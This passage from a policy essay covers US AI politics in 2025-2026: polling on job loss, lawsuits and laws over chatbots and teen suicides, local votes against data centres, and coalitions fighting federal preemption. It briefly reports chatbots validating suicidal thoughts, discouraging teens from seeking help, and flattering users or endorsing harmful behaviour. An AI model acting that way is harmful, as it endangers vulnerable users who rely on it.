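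Many working-class voters see AI as a general threat. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a poll of just over 2,500 of them, commissioned by Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group. Of the respondents, 73 per cent worried that AI would cause job losses in the country, and 62 per cent worried that it would affect them or people close to them. The experiments on automation would suggest a gap in this direction.

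Majorities of respondents expected AI to hurt truckers and delivery drivers, creative workers, retail staff and office staff. Harm was also the most common answer for teachers and healthcare support workers, but fewer than half of respondents gave it. This may be one reason the AFT talks about pupils and pensions.

Of the remedies in the poll, free training for displaced workers had 84 per cent support, and 79 per cent wanted rules that would make companies share the gains from AI through better pay, benefits or hours. A tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for an unemployment fund, had 69 per cent support. The poll did not present arguments about the cost of these ideas, and such arguments have lowered support in experiments. All three would help people after a company had adopted AI, so their supporters may not back the Teamsters' demand to keep a driver in the cab.

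## Children and the neighbours of data centres

Illustrators, drivers and teachers have found most of their allies among other creators and unions. Two other narrow groups have won support from politicians and voters in both parties: children who use chatbots, and people who live near data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The White House, which opposes most state AI laws, has promised to protect both groups.

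### Parents and transcripts

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). In Florida, Megan Garcia had already sued Character.AI, which offers customisable AI companions, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The judge refused to accept free speech as a defence, and the case later settled. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) reported that by March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides or psychiatric hospitalisations.

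The parents also became campaigners. Matthew Raine and Garcia testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and Maria Raine testified in Sacramento on a bill that would be named after her son. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows her holding his photograph at the event where Governor Newsom signed the bill.

The cases of teenagers who died by suicide after talking with chatbots each had an identifiable victim and a short chain of causes, which Keck and Sikkink thought best suited to campaigns. It is unclear from the chat logs how much the conversations contributed to a death, since suicide usually has several causes. Lawmakers and companies acted without waiting for courts to decide. Character.AI barred users under 18 after several lawsuits, and OpenAI added parental controls after the Raine family sued.

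Legislators used statistics as well as stories. The Assembly committee's analysis describes individual teenagers and reports that about a quarter of teens use companion chatbots at least weekly. Both stories and statistics had interested state legislators in the 2021 email experiment.

### A separate deal with OpenAI

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, dates from October 2025 and requires companies to have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. That month Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents on media and technology, sponsored the bill. The bill's supporters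 included paediatricians and the AI policy group Encode, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were among the opponents.

Common Sense Media then proposed to put its rules to California's voters. OpenAI answered in December with a rival ballot measure that largely repeated SB 243, and on 9 January 2026 they merged the two. CalMatters (2026) reports that the joint measure kept independent audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children, but dropped Common Sense Media's proposal to stop minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

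Several of Common Sense Media's allies were angry about the ballot measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, objected that the measure defined "severe harms" so narrowly that it ignored emotional distress. CITED's director complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated without the groups that had lobbied alongside it. He also warned that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure, even if new dangers appeared. In March a wider coalition wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC, which signed that letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue.

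Common Sense Media and OpenAI stopped the campaign. On 26 March, Common Sense Media endorsed the legislature's own bills in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). By July, it was on the same list of supporters as CITED.

This is a fairly good test of whether a concession breaks up a coalition. OpenAI had offered one member much of what it wanted, and the others publicly rejected the bargain, but within months most of the dispute was over. The record companies' licensing deals suggest that money would have made it harder for the coalition to reunite, but no child-safety group stood to receive any, so OpenAI could offer the others only better rules.

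### Adam's Law and its supporters

The bill that followed, SB 1119, became known as Adam's Law. It requires companies to assess risks to children before releasing a companion chatbot, undergo independent audits and set time limits that only a parent can change. Unlike the abandoned ballot measure, it gives families a broad right to sue, including over harmful outputs and missing crisis support. The Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

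OpenAI helped to write California's Adam's Law during months of negotiation and supported the final version. A year earlier, it had argued that state laws would confuse developers and cost them too much. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part in the negotiations, and that Anthropic secured an exclusion because it does not allow users under 18. According to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to Newsom about the bill in the week before it passed.

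In July the Assembly committee listed ten supporters of SB 1119, compared with 34 entries for AB 412, the copyright bill that never reached the Senate floor. The ten included a school district, a mothers' group and Encode, but not the groups, among them a teachers' union, that would support SB 1119 only if its authors strengthened it. Even counting those groups, the bill's breadth of support came mainly from legislators who had little else in common but were willing to vote for it.

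New York followed on 28 October. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the state's law forbids 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors, including flattery, encouraging them to keep secrets and claiming to be a real person with emotions. Congress has moved more slowly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification. A year later it had not become law.

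### What a law for children leaves out

Adults can suffer the same harms. The Assembly committee's list of cases includes a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. The committee also cites OpenAI data suggesting that roughly 560,000 weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania, though psychiatrists have not concluded that chatbots cause these conditions. One likely mechanism is flattery, which doesn't depend on age. In a study the committee cites, AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did.

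The privacy group Oakland Privacy asked SB 1119's authors to extend the bill to all users, but they did not. Adults still have SB 243, with its procedure for suicidal users, but they don't get the new audits or default settings. Some protections would make little sense for adults, because no parent controls their accounts. Others, such as limits on emotional manipulation, could apply to everyone. Naming children as the harmed group made the bill easier to pass, but it also influenced which remedies its authors considered.

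A law for children can also burden adults, because a company must estimate or check everyone's age to know which users are children. California relies on an age-bracket signal that an earlier state law created. New York requires several methods of checking age, including at least one that doesn't depend on government identification, and companies must then delete the age data, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

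The speech objections are harder to answer. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that California's ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers was too vague to obey and would invite censorship. TechNet, an industry lobby, objected that the June version's two-hour daily cap would also restrict a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. Government Technology reports a similar argument against AB 1064, that it could cut teenagers off from tutoring and even from help in a crisis. The Assembly committee's staff believed that governments could restrict what an AI system produces on its own without violating free speech, but the courts have not settled the question.

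The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to a different law that Newsom signed the same day, which bars "addictive" social media features for users under 16. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that EFF expected the law to work as a complete ban for that age group. A coalition that extends its concern for children from chatbots to social media may therefore gain parents and lose digital rights groups.

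### Forty of 41 local votes

Campaigns against data centres grew out of local disputes. On 3 November 2026, data centres lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at thirteen. Of CNBC's 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them altogether. The one measure that data centres won was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

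Some of the measures in Illinois were only advisory, while one in Wisconsin requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. The measures also appeared on the ballot in places where opponents had already organised or a council had taken up the issue, so 40 out of 41 overstates how unpopular data centres are in the average American town.

*Data center politics*, in The McDowell News, reports that Gallup found about 71 per cent of people opposed to a data centre in their area and barely a quarter in favour. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found lower figures, 49 per cent against and 21 per cent in favour, only because its survey offered a neutral answer. Of the respondents who took a side, 70 per cent were against.

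The complaints were mostly about things residents would notice. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, noise from cooling systems, land use and pressure on the local grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Many residents also resented public money going to technology companies. Ruddock quotes an organiser in El Paso who said the same people closing rural schools were giving billions to data centres.

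Supporters of both parties make such complaints. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed charter amendments restricting data centres in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70 per cent of the vote. Nationally, the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a temporary ban on construction, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found Republican politicians raising concerns after hearing from angry supporters. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, changed course on data centres before the election. The Democrats who won that November had often campaigned on data centres as part of a wider message about the cost of living, so the issue could still become more partisan.

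### A dispute over electricity or over AI

People who oppose a data centre near their homes do not necessarily want to regulate AI. A limit of 25 megawatts applies to a building whether it is used to train a chatbot or to store photographs. A developer can also put the same computers in another state, so a town in Ohio does not make any model safer by refusing to host a data centre.

OpenAI responded to the neighbours with offers about utility bills and building sites. Two days after the vote, it promised to pay the electricity and energy infrastructure costs of future data centres that it owns and operates, and to limit secrecy agreements with public officials. Gil (2026), in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*, reports further pledges on water and noise. If these offers satisfy many residents, the dispute was mainly local. If residents still object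 after a company has covered the costs, they may be objecting to more than the data centre itself.

The Annenberg survey found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but it did not report how many of them also opposed a local data centre. The totals imply that between 14 and 49 per cent of respondents held both opinions. More respondents wanted more regulation than opposed a local data centre, so many supporters of regulation did not oppose one.

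The AI Policy Institute's poll offers a better clue, because fewer people wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative included AI rules. Some opponents apparently cared about those rules, or at least would accept them as part of a bargain. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, reading about AI's electricity use worsened people's view of AI more than it increased support for regulating it. Disliking data centres may turn people against AI more easily than it leads them to support particular laws.

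The two causes share an opponent. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) explains that Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI investors, worked against candidates who wanted stricter AI rules or pauses in data centre construction. According to Ruddock, its spending achieved little. Stone's theory suggests that people who blame the same companies can become allies, and a few organisations already work on both subjects. The Center for AI and Digital Policy supported SB 1119, and one of its directors called data centres a "kitchen table issue" in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* goes further, calling data centres "a convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future. That is plausible, but a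 town can pass a zoning rule without taking a position on AI.

### Who can imagine being next

Messages about children or the neighbours of data centres name narrow groups, but most people have a child in the family or can imagine a data centre at the edge of their town, whereas few expect to become illustrators. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said she had fought for Adam's Law "not just as a legislator, but as a parent", and her co-author Buffy Wicks also spoke as a parent. In Ohio, some communities voted before anyone had proposed a data centre there, after seeing what had happened to their neighbours.

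This helps to explain the bipartisan support but can't fully explain it. Most workers can imagine losing a job, yet the Teamsters have failed to keep a driver in every truck. Parents and residents also sought remedies that were easier to obtain. A company could change its settings for teenagers without giving up its main business, so OpenAI could accept Adam's Law. Residents could stop a building by voting, giving up only the jobs and tax revenue it might have brought. Truck drivers, by contrast, want companies to give up most of the savings that make driverless trucks attractive.

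The two campaigns also won different kinds of protection. Adam's Law created audits and incident reports for an AI product, which other campaigners could ask legislators to extend to adults. Local votes protect only the places that hold them, and a refused project may move to a town with less organised residents. MultiState reports that campaigners in Ohio have proposed a statewide ban on data centres needing 25 megawatts or more. They would have to persuade people who live nowhere near a planned site, including some whose towns would welcome the tax revenue.

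## The alliance against blocking state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Parents, singers and illustrators have won most of their AI laws from state legislatures, so a federal law overriding those laws would threaten all three groups. Republicans in Congress attempted such preemption twice in 2025, and a Republican and a Democrat proposed a narrower version in June 2026. Each time, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, collected signatures for a letter of protest. The organizer and the basic demand stayed the same, so the three lists of signers can be compared to track the alliance over thirteen months.

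### Three attempts in thirteen months

In May 2025 House Republicans added to their budget bill a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The House passed the bill, and the Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the consumer group Public Citizen complaining that states would have to choose between protecting their residents and connecting them to the internet.

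Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator behind NO FAKES, nearly accepted a compromise with Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort to block state AI laws. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on copies of a person's voice or likeness. Critics pointed out that the exemptions would not cover laws that placed an undue burden on AI systems. Blackburn, whom the exemptions were meant to satisfy, withdrew a day later, saying that the text could still let big technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

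The vote makes the opposition look firmer than it was. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was going to fail, and few senators wanted to be seen defending it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, but by September 2026 he was negotiating another bill that would override state laws.

Republicans next considered adding the ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Quinlan (2025) reported on 19 November, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that they were circulating new language. Demand Progress sent its second letter that day, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress within a week. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, announced its opposition after a survey of its members. The final bill text, released on 7 December, omitted the ban. President Trump then turned to an executive order against state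 AI laws. The order promised some exceptions, including one for child safety.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people used or deployed the models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

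Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois. It would also have displaced AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. The draft was harder for the alliance to oppose than the moratorium had been, because opposing it meant turning down federal rules that some members wanted.

### Who signed, and who signed again

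The lists of signers that Demand Progress announced in May 2025, November 2025 and June 2026 contain 141, 255 and 138 names. The table below sorts the signers by each organisation's main work, and counts unions of musicians, actors and writers as unions. The last column shows how many November signers signed again in June.

| Type of organisation | May 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 | November signers that returned in June |
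|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | 16 | 19 | 10 | 4 |
| Arts and music groups | 9 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Parents', children's and youth groups | 5 | 26 | 20 | 18 |
| Civil rights, women's and disability groups | 24 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| Consumer groups | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Environmental groups | 8 | 26 | 8 | 4 |
| AI safety groups | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 70 | 138 | 70 | 45 |
| Total | 141 | 255 | 138 | 86 |

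The "others" include privacy and technology policy groups, think tanks, workers' centres, law firms and a few small businesses. In the count of returning signers, a local chapter or campaigning arm is the same organisation as its parent, so Demand Progress and Demand Progress Action match. June signers listed only by a web address count as the organisation that most likely owns the address. Someone else would sort and match a few names differently, so differences of two or three between counts mean little.

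The lists also name some institutions that probably took no official position. In June they include the Minnesota House of Representatives and the Minnesota State Senate, presumably because individual members gave the name of the body they sit in. In November they include Cornell University and New York City's public schools.

The alliance has a stable core, but many organisations signed only one or two of its three letters. About 45 organisations, nearly a third of those that signed in May 2025, signed all three. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, Common Sense Media and the Future of Music Coalition.

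The two 2025 letters overlap far more, with 139 of the 141 names from May recurring in November, but Demand Progress reused most of the May text and may have carried the names over too. The June letter had new wording, so its list is better evidence of who was willing to sign again. The two names missing in November are a Californian branch of the National Organization for Women, whose national body stayed on the list, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety group that kept campaigning against preemption.

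Among the larger categories, parents' groups were the most likely to sign again in June, with 18 of 26 doing so, compared with four of 26 environmental groups and four of 19 unions. Of the 116 organisations that first signed in November, 41 signed again in June. That rate, about 35 per cent, was similar to the 32 per cent among organisations that had signed since May.

Demand Progress had two weeks to collect names after the June draft came out, so lack of time doesn't explain the shorter list. It had sent the May letter five days after a House committee approved the moratorium, and the November letter on the day of Quinlan's report. The moratorium would have stopped nearly every state AI law, whereas the June draft covered only laws on development, so a group concerned with landlords' use of software, for example, had less at stake. The draft also had a Democratic sponsor, and some progressive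 groups may have preferred to complain to her in private.

An organisation that did not sign a letter had not necessarily changed its mind. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and ARI all opposed the June draft without signing the letter, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The privacy organisation EPIC signed both 2025 letters but not the one in June. It has still contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The table counts only signatories to one organisation's letters, so it understates opposition to preemption.

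### From a list of victims to "all of us"

The May 2025 letter, published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), combines narrow and broad frames. It first lists hiring, housing, healthcare, policing and financial services as areas where AI affects Americans. It then gives examples of people already harmed. Chatbots had held sexualised conversations with minors, AI programs had made biased healthcare decisions, and thousands of women and girls had been victims of fake intimate images.

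They named everyone only after this. They blamed Congress, which had passed no comprehensive AI law, for leaving millions of people exposed to discrimination and other present harms, and "all of us" exposed to unpredictable dangers. They said state laws were filling the gap. A later sentence widens in the same way, from rents that hurt working families to civil rights violations, and then to cyberattacks and biological weapons. With this order, a tenants' group could point to the rents and an AI safety group to the weapons, and neither had to accept that the other's problem was more important.

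Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), the November letter, kept these passages almost unchanged. Seven months later, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) dropped the phrase "all of us" but again described harm to children, women and girls, job applicants and patients. It also named particular laws that might be lost, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act on copies of a person's voice and rules in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that require self-driving vehicles to be able to stop safely if the system fails. Most of these states vote Republican, which was probably part of the reason for choosing them.

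The signers of the June letter also doubted that a law could ban rules on AI "development" without endangering rules on use. To stop a model from helping someone build a bioweapon, producing child abuse images or refusing loans on the basis of race, a company must train it not to. Companies could therefore describe almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour as a rule about development. Even if they lost in court, the cost of fighting them might discourage a state attorney general from bringing a case. On this argument, a parents' group and a civil rights group faced the same threat, although their members feared different harms.

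State legislators used a similar list. About 200 of them, from more than 40 states, signed a letter that ARI (2026) published two days before the Demand Progress letter. They wrote of their duty to protect children, workers, artists and creators, families, and consumers, and mentioned communities angry about data centres. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian who wrote AB 412, also signed. Such lists cover nearly everyone with "families" and "consumers", and naming "artists" shows a small group with a lot at stake that it is included.

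### Governors, attorneys general and conservatives

Many opponents of the moratorium would not normally side with Greenpeace. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes 17 Republican governors, who objected that Congress was burying the ban in a budget bill without a public debate, against the intentions of the country's founders. They did not single out any group of victims, saying only that "people" would be at risk until there were basic rules on safety and fairness. Forty attorneys general objected that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and proposed laws, some of them many years old.

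The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended state legislatures' role in protecting "American children and working families" against the worst abuses of big technology companies. The Institute for Family Studies focused on pornographic deepfakes and said the moratorium would block laws in both Republican and Democratic states. The Teamsters called the moratorium a disaster for working people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought a ten-year moratorium was far too long because the technology was moving so quickly and Congress had no plan of its own.

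In November 2025 the attorneys general again gave their own reasons, in a letter that the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent for 36 of them, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They singled out children and older people as vulnerable to scams and harmful conversations, and listed state laws on deepfakes, deceptive messages to voters, rents set by algorithm and spam calls. They were also protecting their own powers, since a ban on enforcement would have taken work away from their offices.

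Demand Progress had cited the attorneys general of Texas and Alabama as officials who wanted to act against AI companies, but neither joined the 36. An official may be willing to use state law against a company but not to oppose his own party in Congress.

None of these conservatives or officials signed the letters from Demand Progress. In the sense used here, the groups on the three lists formed a coalition, while the governors, Heritage and the attorneys general acted in parallel with it. Senators heard the same request from people who seldom agree, and Republican senators could vote against the moratorium by citing states' rights and children, without endorsing anything the unions or environmentalists had said. Parallel campaigns need less trust than a joint one, but they also leave their members with fewer obligations to one another when the next bill comes up.

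### A list of harms or a shared opponent

One explanation for this breadth is that each group found its own grievance in the letters. The arts groups' signatures are consistent with this. The two 2025 letters did not mention artists' laws, and about ten arts and music organisations signed each one. The June 2026 letter discussed unauthorised copies of performers, and 15 signed, although the total number of signatories had fallen by almost half. Twelve of the 15 were new, including the National Association of Voice Actors and the Songwriters Guild of America. However, losing AB 2013 would also have affected these groups, so they may have responded to the bill rather than to the letter.

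The environmental groups do not fit this pattern well. Their number rose from eight to 26 between May and November 2025, and some of the newcomers were campaigning against a single data centre, in Landover or in Pine Island, Minnesota. Yet neither letter mentions electricity, water, pollution or the climate. These groups presumably opposed the technology companies for other reasons, or worried that a ban would also block local rules on data centres. Either way, they joined without needing to see their own members among the victims.

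The number of parents' groups signing rose from five to 26 over the same months, but the passage about children was practically the same in both letters, so the wording can't have caused the increase. Events are a more likely explanation. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August, and parents testified in the Senate in September. By November more parents had organised around chatbots, and Demand Progress had more people to invite.

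The alternative explanation is that the signers shared an opponent and a very simple request. Demand Progress criticized the same opponent in all three press releases but listed different groups first: tech workers, teachers and artists in May 2025, parents and unions in November 2025, and unions and consumer advocates in June 2026. In *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025), its spokesperson called the moratorium a giveaway to "Big Tech CEOs". In *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), she said that only technology executives and their political allies wanted a ban. In *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), a colleague accused the sponsors of giving those executives what they most wanted.

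The May signers wrote that other parts of the budget bill also worried them and that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about some of these, but that they were united against this provision. Like the opponents of SOPA, they could win without agreeing on a replacement. Keeping state laws is especially easy to agree on because it leaves open what those laws should contain, so a Californian union can keep its rules on dismissals while a Republican legislator in Utah keeps his on chatbots.

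On balance, the evidence suggests that the alliance was so large mainly because its members shared an opponent. The list of harms seems to have mattered more for recruiting particular members, such as the arts groups, and for giving legislators of different parties something they could repeat at home. The convener's existing contacts may also explain much of who signed. Separating these explanations would require sending different versions of the letter to similar organisations, which no one has done.

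### What the alliance would agree to build

The June signers proposed that Congress instead set "a strong federal floor", a minimum that states could exceed, and leave state laws in place until Congress offered far stronger protection in each area those laws covered. They thought some parts of the draft were worth passing separately, including federal audit rules, money for worker training and transparency from the largest developers.

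The signers supported a floor, which is a principle about who may legislate, but did not propose a bill to go with it. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026) preferred "any number" of bipartisan bills already before Congress, without choosing one. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* was mainly about what the draft would take away. Some AI safety supporters were more tempted by the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework yet for advanced AI, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its preemption made it harmful overall.

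Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft after seven weeks of comments. Their new bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, overrides state rules only where they impose new duties on developers for transparency, independent audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. States keep their laws on minors, AI use and state purchasing, as well as laws that apply to everyone.

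The concession let the states regulate most of the harms that the signers had listed. Children, consumers and patients would keep their state protections, while the harm that threatens "all of us" would become a federal matter. Parents' groups no longer had their main reason to fight. Groups worried about catastrophe would lose the state laws they had helped pass but gain annual audits and a government power to suspend dangerous models.

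Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that signed both 2025 letters, opposed the June draft but supported the new bill. A release from Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, attributes the change to the narrower preemption. Encode AI, which also signed both letters, called the bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained, according to another release from the office, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Both releases promote the bill and leave out its critics.

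ARI was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's president pointed out that the bill would override state laws at once, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to appear. The ban in the June draft would have ended after three years, but the new bill's ban has no end date. He also feared that courts might read the clause on catastrophic risk as covering safety laws for patients and consumers. Safety groups disagree about more than this bill, but here they disagreed about how much state power to give up in exchange for a federal rule.

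The limited evidence so far is somewhat at odds with the prediction that shared beliefs hold a coalition together after a concession. Public Knowledge left over the scope of a clause, which counts as a detail in Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's scheme. Two safety groups with similar beliefs also reacted differently to the same text. The 45 organisations that signed every letter have not yet faced a vote on the narrower version.

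The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) describes a separate Senate draft by Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could stop the release of an unsafe model. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the main dispute was over who should test the models.

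During the Senate talks, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised doubts in public, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). By 29 September the negotiations had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett, 2026), and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) had warned in August that a dispute over preemption could prevent Congress from overseeing advanced AI at all. If that happens, the alliance will have protected the state laws, but its safety members will still lack the federal tests they want.

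Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. The House Democrats' commission on AI had rejected the June draft, and Ted Lieu, one of its leaders, promised a Democratic framework by the end of 2026. Many of the signers will find it harder to refuse a bill written by legislators who agree with them, and they will have to decide which harm on their list it should address first.

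## Who is said to be harmed by regulation

Opponents of state AI laws also say whom they expect the laws to harm. In his executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump argued that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups in particular, that states are making companies build "ideological bias" into AI models, and that regulation could make the United States lose its race with adversaries. Other opponents point to harm to open-source programmers, or to consumers who would wait longer for useful products.

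### Small companies and open-source developers

The argument that regulation harms start-ups begins with fixed costs. Suppose that complying with a law costs any company $500,000 a year in lawyers and staff. That hypothetical cost would be 25% of income for a start-up that earns $2 million, but 0.05% for a company that earns $1 billion. Differing state laws add to the cost. In *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, Alliance for the Future argued on these grounds that inconsistent rules favour large incumbents, and asked Congress to override some state laws temporarily.

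A legislature can exempt small companies, which answers most of the objection that regulation harms them. California and New York both place the heaviest duties for advanced models on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

An exemption does less for open-source developers, who publish their work for anyone to use and change. Many start-ups build on large models that companies such as Meta have released for free. If a law makes Meta liable for what strangers do with altered copies, Meta may stop releasing models, which would hurt these start-ups even though the law exempts them. This is probably the best argument on behalf of small developers, but it applies only to laws that create liability for other people's actions. A duty to publish a safety plan gives a company little reason to stop releasing models.

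### Growth, China and free speech

In several of the survey experiments, arguments about cost lowered support for regulation. The harm that is hardest to dismiss is injury to people who needed a product that regulators held back. If robotaxis cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a city that keeps them out for a year will have some casualties it could have avoided. Nobody will know which ones, so no family can testify at a hearing that the rule harmed a relative. The argument applies to rules that keep a product off the market, such as California's former prohibition on driverless trucks, but hardly at all to requirements for audits or incident reports.

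It also treats everyone as a consumer. A truck driver gains from cheaper deliveries, but probably not enough to make up for losing their job. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress provide training and apprenticeships for workers by "non-regulatory methods".

The argument about China is mostly an argument for uniform rules. David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made it in a post on X, which MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog, summarised in December 2025. Sacks called AI interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets the federal government regulate, because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and sell it in all fifty. He counted more than a thousand state bills and doubted that America could win the AI race under such a patchwork. R Street Institute's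 *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* adds that the states with the most onerous laws, mainly California and New York, end up setting the rules for everyone. Texans have a fair grievance here, because they can't vote out California's legislators.

These are good reasons to have one national law, but they don't show that it should be a weak one, since a strict federal testing requirement would also end the patchwork. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* points out that the framework contains nothing about chip exports, although some Republicans in Congress had objected when the White House allowed sales of advanced chips to China. A government worried mainly about China might be expected to start with chip exports. Supporters of the sales reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American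 technology.

As an example of censorship, Sacks cited Google's Gemini model drawing historical figures as ethnically diverse, including a black George Washington. He blamed the kind of "ideological meddling" he saw in state laws against algorithmic discrimination. But no state forced Google's mistake, which happened in February 2024, before Colorado had passed the law he complained about.

Opponents have a better case against laws that regulate content directly. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted speech, including satire. The speakers at risk from such laws are diverse, as are their defenders. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Senator Ted Cruz both worried about how the NO FAKES Act would affect satire.

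### SB 1047 and its smaller successor

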